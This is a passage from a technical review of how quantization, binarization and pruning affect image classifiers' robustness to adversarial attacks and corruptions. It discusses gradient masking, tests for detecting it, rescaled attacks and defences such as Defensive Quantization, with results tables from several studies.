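Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, tested small convolutional networks on MNIST. They kept the first layer at full precision and binarized the weights and activations of the hidden layers. In one version they also multiplied the hidden activations by a small learned factor, because binarization makes them much larger. The scaled network had about the same clean error as the full-precision one (1.2% against 1.1%), while the unscaled network had 2.2%.

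The table shows accuracy in percent under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, for networks with 256 filters in the first layer. The transfer attack uses perturbations computed on a small substitute network trained to imitate the target.

| Network | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17 | 73 |
| Binarized, unscaled | 78 | 39 |
| Binarized, scaled | 16 | 54 |

Galloway and colleagues recognized that gradient masking made the plain binarized network look highly robust to the white-box attack. The transfer attack, which has less information, did far more damage to this unscaled network than the white-box attack did, and the apparent robustness vanished when the network had a scaling factor. They traced the masking to the unscaled network's class scores (the "logits"), which were about four times as large as in the other two versions.

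Large scores cause masking through the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. For class $k$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score is $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. If there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by 110, the wrong class has probability $e^{-110}$, or about $10^{-48}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores this probability as zero and the correct class's as exactly 1. Then $p_k - y_k$ is zero for both classes, the gradient at every pixel is zero, and FGSM returns the original image.

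Dividing both scores by 10 reduces the lead to 11 without changing the prediction. The wrong class then has probability $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$, which the computer can store, so the gradient is no longer zero. The gradient is still tiny, but FGSM uses only its sign.

Masking can also be partial. The probability of the correct class rounds to 1 at a lead of about 17, while the probability of the wrong class stays above zero until the lead exceeds 100. Between these points, the attack still has a gradient for raising the wrong score but none for lowering the correct one.

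Galloway and colleagues also found a kind of masking that rescaling does not remove. They trained tiny networks to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With a binarized middle layer, the network learned a reasonable decision boundary, but its gradient had sharp edges and peaks. Doubling the number of hidden units made the gradient flat almost everywhere.

### Randomly drawn weights

Galloway and colleagues got their most impressive results by drawing the binary weights of one layer at random each time the network ran. A stored weight of 0.5, for example, became +1 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise. The network then differs slightly at each step of an iterative attack, so the steps do not add up in a consistent direction.

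The smallest binarized network with random weights kept 71% accuracy after 100 iterations of a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. A binarized network of the same size with fixed weights kept 7%, and full-precision networks without adversarial training kept none. After 1,000 iterations, the accuracy of the network with random weights fell to 38%. The random weights also raised its error on clean inputs to 8%.

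Randomness slows this attack, but an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws before each step, a method called expectation over transformation. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a paper on running language models on local devices, lists it among the ways around masking in quantized networks. Galloway and colleagues did not test this method, so their 38% is an upper bound that a suitable attack would probably lower.

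Their evidence on adversarial training is less open to this objection. After 40-step PGD training, the largest scaled binarized network was 85.6% accurate under FGSM at a budget of 0.3, compared with 85% for its full-precision equivalent. The smallest binarized network was 67% accurate, compared with 80% at full precision. Binarized networks can therefore benefit from adversarial training, but they seem to need more filters to do so, which agrees with the capacity argument of Mądry and colleagues.

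### Quantized weights and quantized activations

Galloway and colleagues binarized weights and activations together. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) also tested quantizing the weights alone. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with either the weights or both weights and activations at 1 to 4 bits, and left the first and last layers at full precision.

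Three of the attacks (FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner) need gradients, and two (SPSA and ZOO) need only the network's outputs. The basic iterative method, BIM, is essentially PGD without the random start. SPSA randomly changes all pixels and infers a direction from the effect, while ZOO estimates the slope for one pixel at a time. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. FGSM, BIM and SPSA had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, while Carlini-Wagner and ZOO searched for a small $\ell_2$ perturbation without a fixed budget.

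| Attack | Needs gradients | Full precision | 1-bit weights only | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89 | 88 | 79 | 87 |
| FGSM | yes | 12 | 11 | 66 | 19 |
| BIM | yes | 7 | 7 | 66 | 6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | yes | 3 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| SPSA | no | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ZOO | no | 0 | 0 | 56 | 83 |

Quantizing the weights alone made no difference to robustness. With the activations binarized too, the network kept 66% accuracy under BIM but only 16% under SPSA, which had the same budget and no access to gradients. The most damaging attack reduced accuracy to 11%, so little of the apparent gain in robustness was real. Binarizing the activations also lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

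The ZOO results show that gradient-free attacks can fail for the same reason as gradient attacks. ZOO moves a pixel by a small amount $h$ in both directions and divides the difference in output by $2h$. The estimated slope is zero if the rounded activations do not change and very large if one of them crosses a jump. With $h = 0.0001$, the 2-bit example above gives a slope of either 0 or about 1,667. The 2-bit network kept 83% accuracy under ZOO, although SPSA reduced its accuracy to zero.

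When ZOO succeeded on the 2-bit network, its perturbations were much smaller on average than those of Carlini-Wagner (0.13 against 0.60). Bernhard and colleagues argue that ZOO estimates the true gradient better than the straight-through estimator where the output is smooth. However, the averages cover only successful attacks, so ZOO's may be lower because it succeeded only on images that were already close to a decision boundary.

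Perturbations transferred poorly between networks of different precision. Bernhard and colleagues found that the input gradients of their networks were nearly perpendicular. Rounding can also cancel a perturbation by mapping the original and altered activations to the same value. They therefore combined the full-precision network with the four fully quantized ones and accepted a prediction only if enough of them agreed. On CIFAR-10, this ensemble made a prediction for 87% of clean images and was right on 90% of those. When the attacker used Carlini-Wagner on the full-precision network alone, 60% of the adversarial images were rejected or harmless. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the network.

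### Tests for gradient masking

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied binarized ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a normally trained full-precision network had essentially no accuracy left, but binarized versions kept between 9% and 78%. The warning signs they and others checked for include the following:

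- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** Gupta and Ajanthan computed PGD images on the full-precision network, and these fooled the binarized network more often than PGD on its own gradients did. The transfer results of Galloway and colleagues and the SPSA results of Bernhard and colleagues show the same sign. It is the clearest of the four, since knowing more about the target should never make an attack weaker.
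- **More steps do not help.** PGD should eventually break almost every image on a normally trained network at 8/255. On the binarized ResNet-18, additional steps brought no improvement, and neither did a careful choice of step size.
- **Accuracy keeps falling with more effort.** Restarting PGD from 20 random points instead of one lowered the accuracy of a fully binarized VGG-16 from 78.0% to 59.3%. The fall from 71% to 38% in the random-weight network of Galloway and colleagues is another example. An attack that is still improving has not yet reached the network's true robust accuracy.
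- **A very large budget leaves accuracy above zero.** This check showed no masking in the binarized ResNet-18. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this to PGD's random starting point, which changes the image even if the gradient is useless.

The step test is ambiguous by itself because accuracy that stays constant as steps increase could mean either that the attack is stuck or that it has already found nearly all the adversarial examples it can. A transfer or gradient-free attack helps tell these cases apart, but its failure is only weak evidence that the first attack was not stuck, as the ZOO results show.

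### Rescaled attacks

Gupta and Ajanthan then repaired the attack. They multiplied the scores $z_k$ by a positive number $\beta$ before the softmax, which cannot change the predicted class. The gradient with respect to the image becomes

$$\nabla_x L = \beta \sum_k \big(p_k(\beta) - y_k\big)\, \nabla_x z_k .$$

If $\beta$ is too large, the differences $p_k - y_k$ round to zero, and if $\beta$ is close to zero, the factor in front makes the whole gradient vanish. They proposed two ways of choosing a value in between.

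1. **Jacobian scaling** sets $\beta$ to the inverse of the average singular value of the matrix of score gradients, estimated on 100 images. If the correct class still has a probability above 0.99, it lowers $\beta$ further.
2. **Hessian scaling** tries 100 values of $\beta$ for each image and picks the one for which the gradient responds most strongly to small changes in the image.

For the adjustment in the first method, they prove that with $d$ classes and a gap $\gamma$ between the highest and lowest scores, the correct class stays below probability $1-\rho$ if

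$$\beta < \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

With ten classes, a gap of 110 and $\rho = 0.01$, $\beta$ must be below about 0.062.

The table shows the effect on normally trained VGG-16 networks at 8/255, as accuracy in percent. AutoPGD used the loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled, and the last column gives the better of the two rescaling methods.

| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoPGD | Square Attack | Rescaled PGD |
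|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Binarized weights | 91.5 | 47.3 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Binarized weights and activations | 89.7 | 78.0 | 0.4 | 16.7 | 0.0 |

Rescaling reduced the fully binarized network's accuracy under attack from 78% to 0.01%. AutoPGD and Square Attack are part of AutoAttack, so the full ensemble would have reduced the accuracy of these two binarized networks to at most 2.0% and 0.4%, exposing the masking without any special treatment. Rescaled PGD also changed more predictions than the combinatorial attack of Khalil and colleagues at every budget, on a small digit network of the type that attack was designed for.

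Bernhard and colleagues found no gradient masking in networks with only the weights binarized, while Gupta and Ajanthan found a lot in their binary-weight networks. The difference is probably due to the size of the scores. Bernhard and colleagues kept the first and last layers at full precision, and their networks' scores varied about as much as those of the full-precision network. Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer, and the average singular value of their score gradients rose from 8.1 to 35.3. On ImageNet, they kept the outer layers at full precision and added scaling factors to the others, as is usual, and ordinary FGSM and PGD broke the binarized networks completely.

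### Robustness that survives stronger attacks

Adversarial training gives binarized networks robustness that rescaled attacks do not remove. Gupta and Ajanthan adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with three methods of binarizing the weights. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was between 41.3% and 42.8%, and the strongest rescaled attack lowered it only to between 39.3% and 42.1%. The full-precision network fell from 48.7% to 47.2%. Binarizing the weights therefore lowered robust accuracy by about five to eight points.

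The same networks show why a fixed scale is a bad choice. Rescaling with $\beta = 0.1$ weakened PGD on one of the binarized networks, leaving it with 54.2% accuracy instead of 41.3%. Adversarially trained networks are less confident, so their gradients are already usable. Shrinking their scores probably makes all the classes almost equally likely, so the attack pushes towards every wrong class at once instead of the nearest one.

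Results for normally trained binarized networks vary more across datasets. *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared seven binarization methods on ResNet-18 using ten attacks. On CIFAR-10, PGD with a budget of 0.03 left the full-precision network with 7.9% of its clean accuracy and the binarized networks with 0% to 4.6% of theirs. Under Evolutionary, an attack that sees only the predicted label, the binarized networks kept 79% to 82% of their clean accuracy and the full-precision network kept 38%. Evolutionary failed to find adversarial examples that PGD found easily, so its results are weak evidence of robustness.

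On ImageNet, the order under white-box attack reversed. At a budget of 0.003, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 budget, PGD left the full-precision network with 2.5% accuracy and the binarized ones with 5.7% to 26.3%. At 0.03, the binarized networks' accuracy fell to zero. To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues built a ten-class version of ImageNet and varied the amount of data and the width of the networks. Full precision was more robust with 6,000 images per class, but binarization was more robust with 1,200, and also when they cut both networks to an eighth of their width. Image resolution did not change the order.

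These experiments suggest that binarization helps when a network has too little data or capacity for its task, but Zhao and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack or a rescaled attack. They also found that perturbations computed on one binarized network transferred well to other binarized networks, while those computed on the full-precision network did not. A transfer test for masking should therefore include a binarized source network.

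Some recent papers still report that low precision protects against small perturbations. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, found that 2-bit and 4-bit ResNet-34 networks kept more accuracy on ImageNet than the 32-bit network at small perturbation budgets, under both PGD and AutoAttack, but lost accuracy more steeply as the budget grew. AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD alone, but it can still overestimate the robustness of networks with quantized activations. On the fully binarized ResNet-18 of Gupta and Ajanthan, AutoPGD left 6.3% accuracy and Square Attack 21.5%, while the rescaled attack left 0.03%. Guesmi and colleagues attribute the advantage of their low-precision networks to distorted gradients, which would mean that it reflects a weakness of the attack.

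Their PGD attack at a budget of 0.03 left a normally trained network with 52.6% accuracy after quantization-aware training, compared with 3.2% at full precision. But another of their results suggests that the attack was weak. It lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained full-precision network only from 78.3% to 74.5%, while the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost more than 40 points at almost the same budget.

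Guesmi and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which replace a small part of the image with a conspicuous pattern. One kind of patch fooled a VGG-16 on 87% of CIFAR-10 images at full precision and 77% at the lowest precision. The success rate of another kind fell from 96% to 49%.

Quantization to 8 bits, which is much more common in practice, seems to cause little gradient masking and no gain in robustness. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested networks that classify imagined movements from recordings of brain activity. Their main network, EEGNet, had 57.4% clean accuracy and 22.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.005. Its accuracy under the same attack was 22.6% with 8-bit quantization after training and 22.5% with quantization-aware training.

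To check for masking, Rehman and Shafique ran PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps in a pilot test and got the same accuracy each time. The 8-bit network from post-training quantization had 22.8% accuracy on perturbations computed on the full-precision network, so the transfer attack was slightly weaker than the direct one, as expected without masking. The input gradients of the two networks also pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. Bernhard and colleagues had found similarities close to zero, but they used at most 4 bits and trained each network separately, while Rehman and Shafique derived the 8-bit networks from the full-precision one.

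Most of these attacks ran on a simulation of 8-bit arithmetic that provides gradients, so Rehman and Shafique also ran the post-training version on a small edge computer, which used 8-bit arithmetic where it could and full precision elsewhere. For EEGNet, its predictions matched the simulation's on about 97% of clean inputs and 98% of attacked ones. Rehman and Shafique did not use AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might lower all of these accuracies. Such an attack would be unlikely to favour the 8-bit networks, though, because their gradients differ so little from those of the original.

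## When quantization reduces or amplifies a perturbation

Rounding makes harmful perturbations harder for an attacker to find. It can also erase or enlarge a perturbation inside the network, depending on the perturbation's size when it reaches the rounding step.

### Rounding a perturbed activation

A network that stores activations between 0 and 1 with 4 bits rounds each one to the nearest of 16 levels, 0.067 apart. An activation of 0.20 lies exactly on one of these levels. If an attack raises it by 0.031, about 8/255, it becomes 0.231 and rounds back to 0.20, so the perturbation disappears. If an earlier layer first doubles the perturbation to 0.063, the activation becomes 0.263 and rounds to 0.267. The next layer then receives an error of 0.067, which is larger than the perturbation that caused it.

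A value near a rounding boundary, such as 0.23, can jump a whole step even under a tiny change.

The average effect depends on where the activations lie. If they are spread evenly between levels, a perturbation of 0.031 pushes 47% of them across a boundary, shifting the rounded value of each by 0.067. The average absolute change is still 0.031, but the root-mean-square change rises to 0.046. Rounding therefore shrinks small perturbations on average only if most activations lie away from the boundaries, for instance because many are close to zero.

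### Defensive Quantization

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found that rounding a trained Wide ResNet's activations to 3 bits reduced adversarial perturbations for attack budgets below about 3/255 and amplified them for larger budgets. They measured the perturbation after the first convolutional layer, as the Euclidean distance between the activations for 128 CIFAR-10 images and those for their adversarial versions, relative to the size of the clean activations. In a VGG-16, this distance also grew from layer to layer, and it grew more with fewer bits. A perturbation small enough to round away in the first layer may therefore be too large to round away in later ones. Lin and colleagues use this "error amplification" to explain why reducing an image's colour depth can defend a network while rounding its hidden activations makes it more fragile.

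Their remedy is to stop the layers from magnifying perturbations. They add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l} \|W_l^\top W_l - I\|^2 ,$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength. For each layer, the squared norm equals $\sum_i (\sigma_i^2 - 1)^2$ plus a constant, where the $\sigma_i$ are the layer's singular values. A singular value of 2 adds 9 to this sum and a singular value of 1 adds nothing, so training pushes the rows of the weight matrix towards being perpendicular and of length 1. Such a layer doesn't increase the Euclidean length of a perturbation. In a ResNet, adding a block's output to its input could still double a perturbation, so Lin and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average.

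They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with activations quantized to 1 to 5 bits and attacked them with FGSM at 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, with $\beta = 0.001$ for the defensive networks.

| Activation bits | Plain, clean | Plain, FGSM | Defensive, clean | Defensive, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8 | 39.3 | 95.9 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 94.7 | 30.2 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 49.8 |
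| 3 | 92.8 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 8.5 | 95.6 | 50.4 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 95.8 | 51.3 |

Plain 5-bit rounding barely reduced clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by nine points, and by 25 points in a VGG-16. With the penalty, the quantized networks were slightly more robust than the full-precision one. The penalty alone raised the full-precision network's accuracy under FGSM by 9.8 points, and rounding added at most 2.7 more. With a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.0003$), the 1-bit network was more robust than its full-precision counterpart, but the other four quantized networks were slightly less robust.

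Lin and colleagues' own PGD results are much less favourable. At 8/255, a normally trained full-precision network kept 1% accuracy and a 1-bit defensive network kept 4%. When both were also trained with PGD, the full-precision network kept 44% and the defensive one 50%. However, this compares a 1-bit network trained with the penalty to a full-precision network trained without it, so it does not separate the effect of rounding from that of the penalty.

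To check for gradient masking, Lin and colleagues also attacked with images computed on a separately trained VGG-16. They report that plain quantization lowered accuracy under this black-box attack too, and that the defensive method consistently raised it. Their detailed CIFAR-10 results contradict the second claim for networks without adversarial training. The defensive network did worse in five of six comparisons, and under transferred PGD at 8/255 its accuracy was 50%, against 64% for the normal network. With adversarial training, it did better than the baseline under the transferred attacks. White-box PGD was far stronger than the transferred attack, so these results are not a sign of masking. However, they make the method's benefit less general than it appears from the FGSM figures.

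### Rounding error in the weights

Lin and colleagues rounded activations. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, applied the amplification argument to weights. If rounding changes a layer's weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, and an attack changes its input from $x$ to $x + \Delta x$, the output changes by

$$W\Delta x + \Delta W x + \Delta W \Delta x .$$

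The first term comes from the attack, and the second comes from rounding and is present even on clean images. The third is neglected as much smaller than the others. The largest singular value of $\Delta W$ is used to measure the rounding term independently of any input.

Adversarially trained networks lost the most accuracy from weight rounding. With 3-bit weights, a normally trained wide ResNet fell from 95.0% to 47.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an adversarially trained one fell from 87.3% to 19.8%. In the adversarially trained network's last layer, the largest singular value of the weight change $\Delta W$ was above 2, so rounding could change the layer's output by a vector more than twice as long as its input.

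Song, Fallon and Li first tried to make a 3-bit network more robust by retraining it on examples that widen the margin between images and decision boundaries. The network kept 90.1% clean accuracy but only 5.9% under PGD. Passing the weights of the last layers through a logarithmic curve raised accuracy under PGD to 86.9%, but accuracy was still only 23.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and did not improve under black-box attacks. They themselves describe the curve as a form of gradient masking, so the 86.9% does not measure real robustness. They also tried Defensive Quantization and found its results "not as good as expected or reported".

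A year later, Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, chose the precision separately for each layer:

1. Train the network adversarially at full precision.
2. Round each layer's weights to 1 bit, and add bits until two conditions hold. The norm of the rounded weights must be at most 110% of the original, and the norm of the rounding error must be at most 0.3, or 1.5 for layers whose original norm is 3 or more.
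3. Do this once with an evenly spaced grid and once with a logarithmic one, whose levels are closer together near zero. Keep the version with the smaller rounding error.

The table shows accuracy in percent for an adversarially trained wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks.

| Weights | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.3 | 46.8 | 54.2 |
| 3 bits, even grid | 19.8 | 17.7 | 19.3 |
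| 3 bits, logarithmic grid | 33.9 | 28.5 | 31.6 |
| 2 to 4 bits, chosen per layer | 81.8 | 48.6 | 60.1 |

The procedure assigned 4 bits to each of the first two layers and the last layer, 2 bits to each of nine others, and 3 bits to each of the remaining twenty. The average is 2.8 bits per layer, so the network recovered because of how the bits were distributed across layers, not because it had more bits overall.

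The recovery of clean accuracy is large and convincing, but the gain over full precision under attack is doubtful. Under gray-box PGD, in which the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 75.7%. Song and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and they chose the thresholds by hand without justifying them.

### Bit widths under attack, corruption and software changes

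*RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the largest comparison of bit widths, found that lower precision made networks more robust to adversarial attacks but less robust to the other perturbations it tested. It covered four ImageNet architectures, each quantized to 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits with three methods of quantization-aware training. Of the 48 networks, 12 failed to train, most of them at 2 bits. The attacks were FGSM, PGD under three norms, and AutoAttack.

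The table gives results for ResNet-50 with LSQ, a method that learns the grid step during training. The attack columns show accuracy in percent at a small budget (0.5/255 for FGSM and PGD). The worst case counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The corruption column shows average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types.

| Bits | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Worst case | Corrupted images |
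|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.6 | 45.6 | 25.3 | 3.0 | 40.4 |
| 8 | 77.5 | 49.0 | 28.0 | 3.5 | 40.1 |
| 6 | 77.4 | 50.8 | 30.9 | 4.4 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 77.0 | 55.2 | 37.8 | 7.2 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 11.1 | 29.6 |

The gain under attack shrinks as the attack gets stronger. At 2 bits, it is 23 points under PGD but only 8 in the worst case. At the medium and large budgets, all the networks have close to zero accuracy.

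Xiao and colleagues did not adequately test these gains for gradient masking. They report no transfer attack and no separate result for Square Attack, and even AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of networks with quantized activations. In their tests, LSQ did better than the other two methods under FGSM and PGD but was more vulnerable to AutoAttack, which points towards masking. The remaining worst-case gain could be real or could reflect a failure of all the attacks.

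Corruption had the opposite effect. At 8 bits, ResNet-50 lost only 0.3 points on corrupted images, although its clean accuracy was higher than at full precision. At 2 bits it lost 10.7 points, four more than it lost on clean images. Predictions also became less stable on image sequences in which a corruption changes gradually. The full-precision network changed its prediction from one frame to the next 7.2% of the time, the 8-bit network 7.9% and the 2-bit network 20.7%. This pattern is consistent with error amplification, since most corruptions alter pixels by far more than 0.5/255, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure the activations.

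Quantized networks were also more sensitive to the software that prepares the images. Xiao and colleagues tested 14 variants, using three image decoders and several resizing methods. For ResNet-18, the standard deviation of accuracy across the variants was 0.5 points at full precision and 1.7 to 2.3 points after quantization. The choice of decoder hardly mattered. Resizing by copying the nearest pixel lowered the 8-bit LSQ network's accuracy from 71.3% to 66.1%, but the full-precision network's only from 71.1% to 69.2%. For an 8-bit network in ordinary use, this resizing mismatch lowers accuracy more than the corruption gap does.

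A small study of weights alone found that the effect of precision reverses with attack strength. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, trained digit classifiers with 100 hidden neurons and weights of 1 to 10 bits. Below an FGSM budget of about 0.01, more bits gave higher accuracy, as they do on clean images. Above it, fewer bits did. Gorsline and colleagues explain this geometrically: coarse weights cannot draw boundaries tightly around the data, so the average distance to a boundary is larger. For $q$-bit weights and $n$ inputs, they estimate this distance as

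$$\bar\epsilon \approx \frac{1}{2^{\,q+1/2}\, n^{3/2}} .$$

For 1-bit weights and 784 pixels, the formula gives a distance of about 0.000016, whereas the critical budget of 0.01 per pixel corresponds to a Euclidean length of 0.28. The formula therefore cannot predict actual distances, and Gorsline and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are very conservative. They used only FGSM attacks and say gradient masking may explain why their ReLU networks did best.

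### Quantization combined with adversarial training

Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* that studies disagree because they apply adversarial training at different stages, or not at all. They quantized a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Without adversarial training, low precision helped only against weak attacks. Under 20-step PGD at 1/255, 2-bit activations raised accuracy by 33 points and 2-bit weights by 7. At 8/255, every network without adversarial training had essentially zero accuracy.

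The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255, in percent, for networks that started from adversarially trained full-precision weights.

| Quantization | 4 bits | 8 bits | No rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 76.2 / 47.8 | 77.0 / 46.6 | 77.1 / 46.4 |
| With further training on clean images | 89.0 / 0.1 | 90.5 / 0.0 | 90.9 / 0.0 |
| With further adversarial training | 76.2 / 48.5 | 77.4 / 47.4 | 77.5 / 46.3 |

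Further training on clean images removed nearly all the robustness, even without rounding. A developer who fine-tunes a robust network on clean data during quantization can therefore lose its robustness while its clean accuracy improves. Li and colleagues write that when they quantize a robust network after training, robustness falls as bit width decreases, but their figures show it rising slightly down to 4 bits. These networks did not converge at 2 bits.

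These 4-bit networks were much more robust than the 3-bit networks of Song and colleagues. The extra bit probably helped, and the grid may have too, since Li and colleagues' post-training method places finer levels where values are more common. Their figures cover one small architecture, and the gains of one or two points are too small to show that rounding adds robustness.

Lower precision can also reduce the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with PGD and found that 2-bit activations lowered white-box accuracy from 50.5% to 48.9% and black-box accuracy from 65.6% to 59.4%. Another 2-bit version, which applied tanh before rounding, seemed to reach 71.0% under the white-box attack but only 61.6% on transferred adversarial images, a sign of gradient masking.

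Some recent methods use perturbations in training to make quantized networks more accurate, rather than to resist attack. *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (2025) adapts adversarial training to perturbations of a network's internal features. *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models* (2026) trains a network under simulated rounding errors before quantizing it, which raised accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by 2.14 points with 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations. A network that tolerates rounding errors may still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, because an attacker chooses the input changes that harm it most.

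Other recent work reports that 8-bit quantization can improve robustness without a separate defence. *GenoArmory* (2025) found that it made attacks on DNA sequence models less successful, with a large effect on one model and almost none on another. A variant that removes outlying values made attacks succeed more often. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites a study in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some query-based attacks better than full-precision ones, but notes that the study only reused existing attacks and ignored hardware-specific weaknesses. Rounding can hinder query-based attacks, as it did with ZOO.

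Experiments with random hardware noise separate the effects of training and quantization more clearly. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) studied networks on analog chips, whose computations are noisy. Quantization alone gave modest protection, and a LeNet-5 tolerated noise better at 8 bits than at 4. Training with noise helped far more, and adding quantization to it made the network smaller but no more robust. The evidence on attacks mostly fits the same pattern, in which the weight penalty or adversarial training provides the robustness and the choice of grid and bit width determines how much of it remains. Low precision reduces robustness most when a network has had neither a weight penalty nor adversarial training, or when a uniform grid of 3 bits or fewer replaces the weights of an adversarially trained network.

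## Pruned image classifiers on corrupted and newly collected images

A network that is fragile under attack may still cope with noise, fog and blur, because these do not target its weak points. In the RobustMQ comparison, 8-bit quantization hardly lowered accuracy on corrupted images, but 2-bit quantization lowered it a lot. The studies below mainly test pruning. Most trained networks on clean images, pruned them with standard methods, and then tested them on altered or unfamiliar photographs.

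### A pruned ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C

Hooker and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 networks at 70% and 90% sparsity on ImageNet-C, averaging accuracy over the severities of each corruption. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last two rows are averages of their figures for the 12 corruption types they list.

| Test images | Dense | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | Points lost at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
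| Clean | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 4.1 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2 | 37.9 | 25.3 | 16.9 |
| Shot noise | 43.8 | 39.9 | 30.8 | 13.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4 | 42.0 | 32.9 | 12.5 |
| Nine other types | 52.9 | 50.8 | 47.8 | 5.1 |
| All 12 types | 50.6 | 48.1 | 43.3 | 7.3 |

Pruning reduced accuracy most on noisy images. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell three to four times as many points on the three noise types as on clean images. It fell 4.0 to 6.0 points on each of the other nine corruption types, close to the drop on clean images. The drops were much smaller at 70% sparsity, at 3.4 to 4.3 points for noise, 1.0 to 2.6 for the other types and 1.7 for clean images.

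Hooker and colleagues report each loss as a percentage of the dense network's accuracy on the same images, which makes the losses look larger than they would in percentage points. At 90% sparsity, the loss was 40% under impulse noise, 7.5% under elastic distortion and 5.3% on clean images. Their main text attributes the 40% loss to shot noise, but their detailed results list 30% for shot noise.

Hooker and colleagues suspect that a network uses much of its spare capacity for rare and atypical images, so that pruning hurts most on those. As evidence, they examined the clean test images on which pruned and dense networks tend to disagree. When the pruned networks had 90% sparsity, the dense network classified 39.8% of these images correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. They also asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images, half of them from this group. The volunteers judged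 that 43.6% of the images in the group required a choice between very similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others.

However, the volunteers marked 13.7% of the affected images as blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted, compared with 14.4% of the others. The images that pruning affects in the clean test set are therefore mostly ambiguous, and this does not explain why noise hurts pruned networks so much.

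### Prune potential

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked how many weights one can remove before a network gets worse on a given kind of image. They call the answer the network's prune potential. For a dense network with $p$ weights $\theta$ and images from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, it is

$$P(\theta, \mathcal{D}) = \max_{m}\Big(1 - \frac{\|m\|_0}{p}\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}}(m \odot \hat\theta) - \mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta) \le \delta,$$

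where $m$ is a mask that the pruning procedure produces, $\hat\theta$ are the retrained weights and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the error rate on $\mathcal{D}$. Liebenwein and colleagues set the margin $\delta$ to half a percentage point.

Suppose a dense network has 10.0% error on clean images, and its pruned versions at 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% sparsity have 9.8%, 10.1%, 10.4% and 11.2%. Its prune potential on clean images is 90%. If the errors on noisy images are 30.0% for the dense network and 30.3%, 30.9%, 32.0% and 35.0% for the pruned ones, its prune potential there is only 50%.

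Liebenwein and colleagues trained each network on clean images, then repeatedly pruned it and retrained the remaining weights for the full training schedule. They tried two methods for removing weights and two for removing filters. The table gives the prune potential, as a percentage of weights, for the simplest method of each kind, which removes the weights or filters of smallest magnitude. The corrupted images have severity 3 out of 5. The researchers computed the potential separately for each corruption, so the table shows both the average and the worst case.

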